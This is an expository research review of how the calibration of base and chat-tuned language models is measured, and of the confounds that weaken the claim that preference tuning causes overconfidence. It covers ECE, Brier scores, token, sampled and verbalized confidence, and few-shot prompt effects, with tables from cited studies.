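# Confounds in Comparing the Calibration of Base and Chat-Tuned Language Models

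## The comparison and the argument built on it

Calibration is the agreement between a predictor's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Since 2023, researchers comparing pairs of language models have often found that the base model, which has had only the first phase of training, is well calibrated, while the chat model made from it is overconfident, meaning that its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. A common explanation is that preference tuning, the part of the later training that rewards answers people like, causes the overconfidence. Whether the contrast supports that explanation depends on how similar the two measurements were and on what else changed between the two models.

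### Base models and chat models

Given any text, a large language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the end of the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents, which produces a *base model*. In *GPT-4*, the 2023 page announcing the model of that name, OpenAI describes training text full of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, strong and weak reasoning, and statements that contradict each other.

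A base model continues text, and a question can plausibly be followed by an answer, another question, or a forum reply saying the question belongs in a different thread. OpenAI notes that its base model needs careful prompting to respond to a question with an answer. Researchers usually use a few-shot prompt, which puts solved examples before the test question.

*Post-training* is all the training that turns a base model into a *chat model*. It typically begins with instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects instructions with good answers and trains the model to predict the tokens of those answers. This is still next-token prediction, but on a much narrower range of text. Preference tuning is another part of post-training and usually comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer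 trains a reward model to predict which answer they will prefer, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Post-training also trains the model on a chat template, the special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

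### How researchers score calibration

Scoring calibration takes two numbers for each answer: a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and a verdict $z$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(z = 1 \mid c = q) = q$$

for every value of $q$. Of the answers that carry confidence 0.7, 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. This is a property of a whole set of answers, and it is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.7 and which is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence offers no help in finding the mistakes.

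The usual score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence (ten bins of equal width is a common choice), takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

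Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with confidence 0.9, and three are right, so accuracy in that bin is 0.6 and the gap is 0.3. It gives the other five with confidence 0.3, and two are right, so accuracy is 0.4 and the gap is 0.1. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. Average confidence over all ten answers is 0.6 and accuracy is 0.5, so the model is overconfident by 0.1 overall. The two results differ because the model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and ECE ignores the sign of each gap. A high ECE alone therefore does not establish overconfidence.

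The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and verdict,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2,$$

and comes to 0.29 for the ten answers above. AUROC ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the probability that a right answer, drawn at random, has higher confidence than a wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}),$$

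where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer, $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one, and a tie counts as half. For the ten answers it is 0.60, a little better than a coin toss.

These scores can disagree. If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.5, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score would have improved slightly to 0.25, but its AUROC would have fallen to 0.5, no better than chance. If a well-calibrated model adds the same amount to all its confidences, its AUROC stays the same but its calibration gets worse. In this literature, "worse calibrated" usually means a higher ECE, which doesn't measure how well a model's confidences separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

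### The GPT-4 plots and their successors

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the contrast famous with two plots, one for the base model and one for the same model after post-training. The questions came from an unspecified subset of MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each question, OpenAI took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, sorted them into bins, and plotted the share of correct letters in each bin. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal on such a plot. The base model followed it almost exactly, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as large.

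Each question contributes four points to these plots, one for each letter, rather than only the model's top-ranked letter. If the four probabilities add up to one, their average is 0.25, and exactly a quarter of the letters are correct, so average confidence cannot exceed average accuracy. Overconfidence instead shows up as probabilities that are too high for the top-ranked letter and too low for the rest. Counting all four letters also makes the ECE smaller. A model that puts all its probability on one letter and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.30 when scored only on its chosen answers, but 0.15 when scored over all four letters. The 0.074 for GPT-4 may therefore understate how overconfident the post-trained model was in the answers it would have given.

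GPT-4 is now an old model, and OpenAI has not repeated the comparison in its later reports. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. The newer evidence comes mainly from open-weight models, whose base and chat versions anyone can run.

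That evidence points the same way. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six such pairs on MMLU, taking confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. The chat versions, run with their chat templates, had higher accuracy in every pair and worse calibration in every pair:

| Model pair | Accuracy, base → chat | ECE, base → chat | Brier score, base → chat |
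|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.11 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.24 |

The ECE rose by 15.8 percentage points on average, but the increase for the small Gemma model was about seven times that for the large Llama model. Any effect of post-training on calibration therefore varies in size between models.

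The pattern also extends beyond multiple choice. Tan and colleagues used TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. The chat versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 were all worse calibrated than their base models. Tan and colleagues then passed each chat model's answers to its base model and used the base model's probabilities for those same tokens as the confidence. The answers, and therefore the accuracy, stayed the same. On TriviaQA the ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.21 to 0.03 for OLMo 2. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, using the base models' probabilities also lowered the ECE, but only to between 0.23 and 0.32. So a base model's probabilities don't reliably indicate correctness on every kind of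 question, at least when a chat model wrote the answers.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, also report a severe loss of calibration after post-training, and find that averaging a model's weights from before and after can recover much of it. By now it seems unlikely that the contrast is specific to GPT-4, though what causes it is a separate question.

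### Two accounts of the overconfidence

The preference-tuning account begins with a reason to expect good calibration from a base model. Pretraining penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Imagine a large group of exam questions that the model cannot tell apart, where the text continues with "B" in 70% of cases and "C" in the rest. If the model gives "B" a probability $q$ and "C" the remainder, its expected penalty is

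$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1 - q),$$

which is smallest at exactly $q = 0.7$. Any more or less confidence costs something. Where the training text mostly gives correct answers, matching the text means matching the truth.

Preference tuning replaces this objective with another. The standard form of RLHF maximizes the reward $r$ minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The model that does this best gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability

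$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives "B" 0.7 and "C" 0.3, the reward model scores "B" one point higher throughout the group, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds on "B" by $e^2$, from 7:3 to about 17:1, so confidence rises from 0.70 to about 0.95, but the model is still right on 70% of the questions. In the objective, only the penalty for moving away from the starting model pulls the probability back toward 0.7, and that penalty is traded off against the reward.

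Proponents have described more specific ways that tuning could damage calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the damage to "preference collapse", in which tuning concentrates probability on the preferred answer and neglects alternatives that might be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also recount earlier findings that reward models tend to favour confident responses whether or not they are right, so training against such a reward encourages a model to sound sure. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activations of base models that corresponds to confidence. Pushing the chat versions' activations along that direction changed the confidence those models stated in words, in all three model families tested. This fits the idea that post-training preserves a usable confidence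 signal but impairs its expression, although the experiment does not show which stage of post-training is responsible.

The pretraining account starts from the observation that encyclopedias, textbooks and forum replies mostly assert things. Someone who does not know the answer to a question online usually scrolls past it, so the written record contains many confident answers and few admissions of ignorance. A model that imitates this record will phrase its answers assertively too. If people who write that they are "95% sure" are right much less often than that, the model will also reproduce their error along with their phrasing. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention this kind of imitation as a possible reason that verbalized confidence, the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked, is too high.

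None of this conflicts with the GPT-4 plots. A base model asked when a bridge opened might give probability 0.4 to "It opened in 1931" and 0.3 to "It opened in 1932", with the rest spread over other years. Those probabilities can be perfectly calibrated even though every sentence the model might produce is a flat assertion. A reader sees only one of those sentences, without its probability. In the strongest form of the pretraining account, then, the base model's token confidence (confidence read from the probabilities of the answer's tokens) is well calibrated, and the overconfidence is in the wording and the stated percentages. Post-training has the smaller role of selecting one assured voice from the many in the training text. If this account is right, a base model will also look overconfident when a researcher asks it to state its confidence.

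The two accounts can both be true. Preference tuning could sharpen the token probabilities while the assertive wording comes from the training text, and a person using the assistant would encounter both effects.

### The argument and what can go wrong with it

Laid out step by step, the case against preference tuning runs as follows.

1. The base model's confidence matches its accuracy.
2. The chat model's confidence exceeds its accuracy.
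3. Both confidences are the same quantity, measured in the same way.
4. The two models differ only in preference tuning.
5. So preference tuning causes the overconfidence, and pretraining text does not.

Few researchers would endorse all five lines of the argument. OpenAI claimed only that its post-training process as a whole reduced calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* comes closer to the full argument. It notes that pretrained models are typically well calibrated and preference-tuned ones poorly calibrated, and concludes that poor calibration is a side effect of preference tuning. Looser discussions often leave premises 3 and 4 unstated, although the argument depends most on them.

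A confound is a difference between two groups, other than the difference under study, that could produce the result by itself. If patients at one hospital die more often than at another, the doctors may be worse, or the patients may have been sicker on arrival. Comparisons of base and chat models offer many such openings:

| What may differ | An example | Premise under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of confidence | Token probabilities for the base model, a stated percentage for the chat model | 3 |
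| The prompt | Solved examples for one model, a chat template for the other | 3 |
| Readable answers | The researcher discards outputs with no clear answer, and one model produces more of them | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Sampling and reasoning | One model reasons at length first, the other answers at once | 3 |
| Accuracy and scoring | The chat model gets more questions right, or the score hides the sign of the error | 1 and 2 |
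| Other training | Instruction tuning comes before preference tuning | 4 |

A confound can work against the conclusion. In the experiments of *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, without correcting the confidence itself. Higher accuracy can therefore hide overconfidence. All six pairs on MMLU gained accuracy, yet their ECE rose, so better answers can hardly explain that result. Getting readable answers is a separate problem, which multiple-choice letters largely avoid. OpenAI cautioned in its report that free-response questions did not allow an even comparison of the two GPT-4 models.

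Premise 4 is doubtful because an ordinary chat model has also been through instruction tuning, and *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that most of the damage to calibration came from that stage. Even a comparison that fully satisfies premise 3, with the same questions, prompt and probabilities, can leave open which part of post-training was responsible.

The last step has a gap that matching prompts or models cannot close. If premises 1 to 4 are true, preference tuning raised the kind of confidence being measured. Concluding that pretraining text plays no part also requires assuming that its influence would have appeared in the base model's score. Under the pretraining account, that assumption is false for token probabilities. Preference tuning may also depend on pretraining, because a reward for sounding sure can take hold only if the model already produces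 some answers that sound sure, and a base model trained on human prose produces plenty.

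## What is being measured as confidence

Premise 3 requires that the same quantity be measured as confidence in the base and chat models. Researchers use "confidence" for at least five quantities, and the same model can appear cautious on one and overconfident on another. An exam question, invented along with the model's numbers for it, shows how much these quantities can differ. The question is which electrolyte disturbance a thiazide, a common blood pressure drug, is most likely to cause: (A) hyponatraemia, (B) hyperkalaemia, (C) hypocalcaemia or (D) hypermagnesaemia. The right answer is A, low blood sodium.

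### Five readings of one answer

The simplest kind of token confidence is the probability of an option letter. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives the token "A" a probability of 0.45 and gives 0.09 to " A", a separate token that starts with a space. With both spellings added, B, C and D get 0.34, 0.01 and 0.01, and the remaining 0.10 goes to words such as "The". The model's confidence in A is then 0.45 if a researcher counts only the token "A", 0.54 if they add the two spellings, and 0.60 if they also divide by the 0.90 that the four letters share. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) adds up spellings, treating "A", "A.", "A)" and "a" as one answer.

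If the model writes the answer out, there are more choices. Say "hyponatraemia" consists of three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.98. The probability of an answer $a$ with $n$ tokens, after a prompt $x$, is the product

$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid x, a_{<i}),$$

which is 0.44 here. Every extra token lowers the product, so long answers look doubtful however well the model knows them. Many researchers therefore use a length-normalized probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

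$$c_{\text{tok}} = P(a \mid x)^{1/n}.$$

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses this definition, which gives 0.76. Some studies use only the first token, which would give 0.9 but be useless here because all four options begin with the same three letters.

The length-normalized figure is not the probability of the answer. If "hyperkalaemia" has the same first and last token probabilities and 0.35 in the middle, its geometric mean is 0.68. The two answers' confidences then add up to 1.44, even though at most one answer can be right. The pretraining penalty is a reason to expect calibrated next-token probabilities, but not a reason to expect their geometric mean to match accuracy.

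The product has its own weakness, which is that it covers only one string. "Low sodium" is the same answer and has a separate probability. *Sampled confidence* gets round this by running the model several times and counting agreement. For an answer $\tilde{Y}$ and $M$ samples $\hat{Y}_i$, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, write it as

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}.$$

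If six of ten runs give A and four give B, the sampled confidence in A is 0.6. When the model answers immediately with a letter and the researcher samples from its unaltered probabilities, the sampled confidence is a rough estimate of the letter probability, with a standard error of about 0.15 for ten samples. For free-text answers, the sampled confidence also depends on the rule for deciding when two phrasings mean the same thing.

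*P(True)* comes from a second prompt. The researcher shows the model the question with the proposed answer "hyponatraemia", asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False, and records the probability the model assigns to the option "True", say 0.70. Each proposed answer gets its own prompt, so the values for the four options need not add up to one.

To measure verbalized confidence, the researcher asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes "90%". That number is generated text. The token "90" may have had a probability of 0.4 and "80" a probability of 0.3, and the procedure doesn't tie either percentage to the 0.60 probability of the letter A.

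Assertive wording contains no number, so someone has to decide how sure it sounds before it can be scored for calibration. For example, a patient asks about her tablets, and the model writes that thiazides cause hyponatraemia. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) deals with an easier case, in which models choose among phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". It converts these phrases into probabilities using a survey of 123 people. The thiazide statement contains no such phrase, but if readers take it to mean about 95%, the same model's confidence in the same answer ranges from 0.44 to 0.95, depending on how it is measured.

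### Flat sentences from calibrated probabilities

Suppose a model is given 1,000 questions and on each one answers A in six of ten samples and B in four. A is right on 600 of the questions and B on 400. The model's probabilities are calibrated, since answers with probability 0.6 are right 60% of the time and those with probability 0.4 are right 40%. But each sample states its answer without expressing any uncertainty. A user who asks a question once gets a right answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the wording conveys 95% confidence, it is overconfident by 43 percentage points, even though a plot of the probabilities against accuracy will show no error.

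To convey its uncertainty to the reader, the model would have to write "probably A", and the probability of that sentence depends on how often similar text contains hedges. If a textbook never hedges and the model cannot predict which of two answers it will give, the model minimizes its pretraining loss by dividing its probability between two unhedged sentences, because any probability on a hedged one would increase the loss. Minimizing next-token loss can therefore produce both good token calibration and unhedged wording.

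The errors in token confidence and in worded confidence can move in opposite directions. Suppose more training raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.95 on every question, while A remains right on 600 of them. Token confidence in A is now 35 points too high. But a user who asks once sees A more often and gets a right answer with probability 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59. Because the answers are more often right and their wording is still unhedged, the wording's overconfidence falls from 43 points to 36.

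The GPT-4 base model's near-perfect calibration curve cannot refute the claim that pretraining text teaches models to sound too sure, because the curve shows only the probabilities the model assigned to answer letters, while the claim is about how models word their sentences. Testing the claim would require scoring how confident the wording is in outputs from both the base and chat-tuned models.

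### Early comparisons of the signals

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) was the first large study of P(True), and it mostly tested base models. Models of up to 52 billion parameters answered trivia, arithmetic and programming questions and then judged their own sampled answers. With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated, staying close to 50% for typical answers rather than running high. With twenty examples, calibration became reasonably good, and the answers that the largest models rated above 50% were right far more often than their answers overall. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

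The form of the question also affected calibration. When Kadavath and colleagues asked the largest model to judge supplied answers, one correct and one randomly chosen wrong option per question, it was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. When they replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", the letter probabilities became much less calibrated because the model gave that option too little probability. These results came from models without preference tuning, and the paper tested preference-tuned models only in a short experiment on temperature.

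Tian and colleagues turned to chat models a year later and reported something that surprised them: the confidence these models put into words was often better calibrated than their probabilities. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 (70B) on trivia, on science exam questions, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Most of the models were closed, so the "conditional probability" in their results is a sampled confidence, the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. For GPT-4, asking for a guess and a probability together lowered the ECE from 0.08 to 0.02 on trivia, from 0.22 to 0.20 on science and from 0.45 to 0.35 on TruthfulQA. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each did much more on the two harder sets, bringing the ECE to 0.06 and 0.20. (They describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error, so these values may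 not be on the same scale as other papers'.)

The advantage had exceptions even then. Claude 1's stated probabilities had a higher ECE than its sampled ones on two of the three sets, and on all three they were less useful for identifying which answers to trust. Asking GPT-3.5 for the probability in a second turn, after its answer, gave an ECE of 0.34 on the science questions, compared with 0.26 for sampling.

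Two other early studies are usually cited on the opposite side. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, asked four chat or instruction-tuned models to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. They also computed length-normalized token confidence and chose a cut-off for it on a separate fifth of the data. They counted how often each signal was correct, meaning that it marked a right answer as certain or a wrong answer as uncertain. Token confidence was correct more often for all four models, including ChatGPT (67% against 53%) and Llama 2 7B (73% against 45%).

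Those percentages favour the token signal, though, because only that signal had a cut-off fitted to the task. Llama 2 answered 30% of the questions correctly, so a rule that marked every answer "uncertain" would have been right 70% of the time. The token signal beat this rule by two points. The stated "certain" is clearer evidence of overconfidence, since Llama 2 attached it to wrong answers on 53% of all questions. The more durable result may be that the two signals are only loosely related, with a rank correlation between 0.22 and 0.37 on individual questions from the main dataset.

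Xiong and colleagues found that stated percentages mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and were well above the models' accuracy on a set of school maths problems. They suggest that the models may be imitating the way people talk about confidence. Agreement among samples identified wrong answers better than stated percentages did. This is compatible with what Tian and colleagues found, because a stated percentage can be overconfident and rank answers poorly but still have a lower ECE than sampled confidence that is more overconfident. Revisiting this literature, Kim and Kang show that token confidence depends heavily on the text placed before the answer, so some of these comparisons might have had the opposite result under another prompt.

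These models are old, and the studies compare signals within a model more than they compare models. Tian and colleagues did compare the log probabilities of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 (70B), and found that the chat version was generally worse calibrated, but they asked only the chat version to state its confidence.

### Base models asked for a percentage

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence in three other ways, using the same six pairs of models and the same MMLU questions as in their letter-probability experiment. They recorded it as P(True), as a percentage from 0 to 100, and as a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they spaced evenly between 0 and 1. They ran the chat versions with their chat templates and placed the answer in the assistant's own turn, a placement that itself raises confidence.

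| Model pair | P(True), ECE, base → chat | Percentage, ECE, base → chat | Phrase, ECE, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.19 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.41 | 0.27 → 0.45 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.45 → 0.65 | 0.41 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.40 → 0.68 | 0.36 → 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.02 → 0.65 | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.35 → 0.55 |
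| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.04 → 0.32 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.46 |

The chat version is less well calibrated than the base version in every comparison. The base versions' letter probabilities had ECEs between 0.04 and 0.10, but the percentages they gave when asked had ECEs from 0.17 to 0.52, so base models' reputation for good calibration does not extend to their stated confidence.

ECE measures the size of calibration errors but not their direction, so it doesn't by itself show that these errors are overconfidence. Each model rated its confidence in all four options, not only the one it would have chosen, so exactly a quarter of the rated answers are right. If every confidence rating were too low, the ECE would equal 0.25 minus the average rating and could not exceed 0.25. Five of the six base models exceed that limit for percentages, and all six exceed it for phrases, so at least part of the error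 in those cases must be overconfidence. The exception, Llama 3.1 (70B), has an ECE of 0.17 for percentages and could be wrong in either direction. None of the base models exceeds the limit on P(True).

The Brier scores suggest that the five models wrote some number between 60% and 77% for almost any option, though other patterns could give similar scores. If a quarter of the options are right, a model that gave every option 71% would have an ECE of 0.46 and a Brier score of 0.46² + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.40. The base version of Gemma 3 (4B) had an ECE of 0.46 and a Brier score of 0.39. Each of the five had a Brier score within 0.03 of what a constant high percentage would produce. Llama 3.1 (70B) scored much better than a constant percentage would, so its percentages did separate right options from wrong ones.

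The same check makes the P(True) results somewhat less impressive. A constant confidence of 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The base version of Gemma 3 (4B), which had the lowest ECE in the table, had a Brier score of 0.188. It is well calibrated in the same way as a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Llama 3.1 (70B) had a similar ECE but a Brier score of 0.10, which requires knowledge of the answers.

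There is direct evidence that the chat models were overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues added up the confidence each model gave to the four options of a question, which should come to 100%. Averaged over the models, the total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method. The average option therefore got between about 50% and 79%, although only one in four was correct. They don't report these totals for the base models.

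Rating every option also makes the problem look bigger than a user would find it. Suppose a model is right on 73% of questions, as the base version of Gemma 3 (27B) was, and gives 90% to its chosen answer and 70% to each of the other three. It is overconfident by 17 points on its chosen answers. Over all four options, its average confidence is 75% and the ECE is 0.50. The large percentages in the table show that these models rate wrong options far too highly, but they don't measure how overconfident the models would be about their own answers. Tian and colleagues came closer to measuring that by asking for the model's best guess.

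For that reason, the letter-probability ECEs are not a fair baseline for the percentages. The paper describes both experiments as covering all four options, but the letter figures cannot have been computed that way. The chat version of Gemma 3 (4B) answered 58% of questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.42. Averaged over four letters whose probabilities add up to at most one, that score could not exceed 0.36. The figures are consistent with scoring only the top letter. P(True) is a better baseline because it covers the same four options as the percentages and, like them, its values need not add up to one. The base models had an average ECE of 0.10 on P(True) and 0.39 on percentages, so most of the gap remains.

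There are two further reasons for caution. The researchers took whichever number from 0 to 100 had the highest probability, after correcting for how probable each number was without the question, instead of letting the models write freely. The base models also saw no solved examples, which Kadavath and colleagues had found to matter a good deal for P(True). Some of the base models' error may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the task rather than a habit learned from confident writers. Still, the pretraining account predicted that a base model would look overconfident when asked to state its confidence, and five of the six did before any preference tuning. The rise from base to chat is just as consistent, so post-training worsened a signal that was already poor.

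### Comparisons that hold the signal fixed

Comparing the base models' P(True) with the chat models' percentages mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of changing how confidence is measured. The average ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.61 in this comparison, and more than half of that rise comes from the change in measure. Switching the base models from P(True) to percentages raises their ECE from 0.10 to 0.39, and post-training accounts for the remaining rise to 0.61. Taken in the other order, post-training raises the ECE of P(True) from 0.10 to 0.29, and the switch to percentages accounts for the rest.

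Any comparison of a base model's token confidence with a chat model's verbalized confidence has this defect, so premise 3 fails for it. The same is true of comparing token confidence with the tone of an assistant's replies, which is the form the argument usually takes in casual discussion. Comparing signals within one model, as Tian and colleagues did, is a sound way to choose which signal to rely on, but it cannot show what training did. Only letter probabilities and sampled confidence can be substituted for each other with little harm, provided that the model answers immediately with a letter and the sampling doesn't alter its probabilities.

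This objection does not apply to comparisons that use the same signal for both models, and these consistently found worse calibration after tuning. The calibration of letter probabilities got worse from base to chat in GPT-4 and in all six open pairs. In those six pairs, the calibration of P(True), percentages and phrases also got worse. So did the calibration of token confidence in written-out answers in the three pairs that Tan and colleagues tested on TriviaQA. Moore and colleagues compared 15 base models of 1 to 13 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions, using the same measures of output probabilities, and report that tuning significantly degraded calibration. Each of these results supports a claim about the signal it measured, as long as the prompts were also comparable. None of them supports a claim about assertive wording, because the studies either read probabilities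 or asked for a confidence, and did not score how sure the models sounded when nobody had asked.

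## Few-shot prompts, instructions and chat templates

Even when researchers measure the same signal in both models, they rarely give them the same input. Base models usually get solved examples, while chat models get an instruction, often without examples. The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text before it, so some of the difference in calibration may come from the prompts.

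### Why base models get solved examples

Without examples, a base model may give much of its probability after "Answer:" to something other than an option letter. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate this uncertainty about format from uncertainty about the answer. If $F$ stands for replies that open with an option letter, the probability of a letter $y$ after a prompt $x$ is

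$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, F)\,P(F \mid x).$$

Suppose a base model gives B 70% of the probability it assigns to the answer letters, and B is right on 70% of such questions. If the letters together get a probability of only 0.4, the measured confidence in B is 0.28, and the model looks underconfident by 42 points. Adding five solved examples to the prompt, each ending in a letter, might raise the letters' total to 0.98. The measured confidence then rises to 0.69, although B's share of the total is still 70%.

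He and colleagues found this pattern in the first two generations of Llama, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested base and chat versions on seven benchmarks, with no examples and with five. On MMLU, the base versions without examples were underconfident and assigned little total probability to the option letters. With five examples, they were well calibrated. The chat versions tended to start with an option letter even without examples. They were overconfident in both settings, and the examples barely changed their ECE. In conversational prompts, examples did change the chat versions' calibration, but the models remained overconfident.

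For these older models, the chat versions had the higher average ECE either way, so the difference in prompts did not create the gap. It did affect how to interpret the gap, because without examples the ECEs compare an underconfident base model with an overconfident chat model. Dividing each letter's probability by the letters' total cancels $P(F \mid x)$, which should make a multiple-choice comparison depend less on the examples. He and colleagues got a similar benefit by labelling the options "(A)", "(B)" and so on and reading the letter's probability after the opening bracket, which clearly narrowed the difference between zero and five examples.

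### What else the examples change

*Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) recounts earlier work by Min and colleagues, who traced the success of few-shot prompts to the set of labels, the kind of input and the prompt format shown in the examples. Labelled film reviews, for instance, show that the possible answers are "Positive" and "Negative" rather than "good" or "four stars". They also suggest how common each label is, but four or five examples are too few to estimate this well.

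In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured how much incidental features of the prompt affect GPT-3, a base model from 2020. With four labeled reviews in the prompt, the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version ranged from 54% to 93% depending only on their order. When three Positive examples came first and one Negative example came last, the model answered Negative nearly 90% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each. On factual questions, half of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although only a quarter should have.

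Zhao and colleagues isolated this bias by replacing the test review with "N/A" after one Negative and one Positive example. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%. They use "calibration" to mean correcting this kind of bias, which they note is different from matching confidence to accuracy. The bias still affects how well confidence matches accuracy. Suppose a model's probabilities would otherwise be perfectly calibrated, and the prompt multiplies the odds on Positive by 0.618/0.382, or about 1.6. A review with a 70% chance of being Positive then gets 79%, which is 9 points too high. A review with a 70% chance of being Negative gets only 59% for Negative, which is 11 points too low. Both errors raise the ECE, but they nearly cancel in the average confidence.

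Few-shot examples can introduce label bias only in a model that receives them. If a researcher gives five examples to the base model and none to the chat model, the examples may improve the base model's calibration by showing it the answer format, but worsen it by biasing the model toward certain labels. These two effects won't necessarily cancel out.

Few-shot examples also influence how assertively a base model words its answers. If every example answer is a bare letter such as "B", a model that continues the pattern will give almost no probability to "probably B". This doesn't matter in a study of letter probabilities, but it would predetermine the result of a study of assertive wording. Stated confidences in the examples can also bias the model's own. If four examples give "90%", the model's tendency to repeat answers from the prompt could lead it to write "90%" for the test question,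 whatever it would have written otherwise.

### Calibration as the number of examples grows

Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with more examples. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, report a less regular course for smaller base models. They ran LLaMA (30B) with zero to eight examples, repeated each test ten times and averaged the results. These are its ECEs on their four text classification tasks:

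| Task | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Entailment, three labels (CB) | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Entailment, two labels (RTE) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

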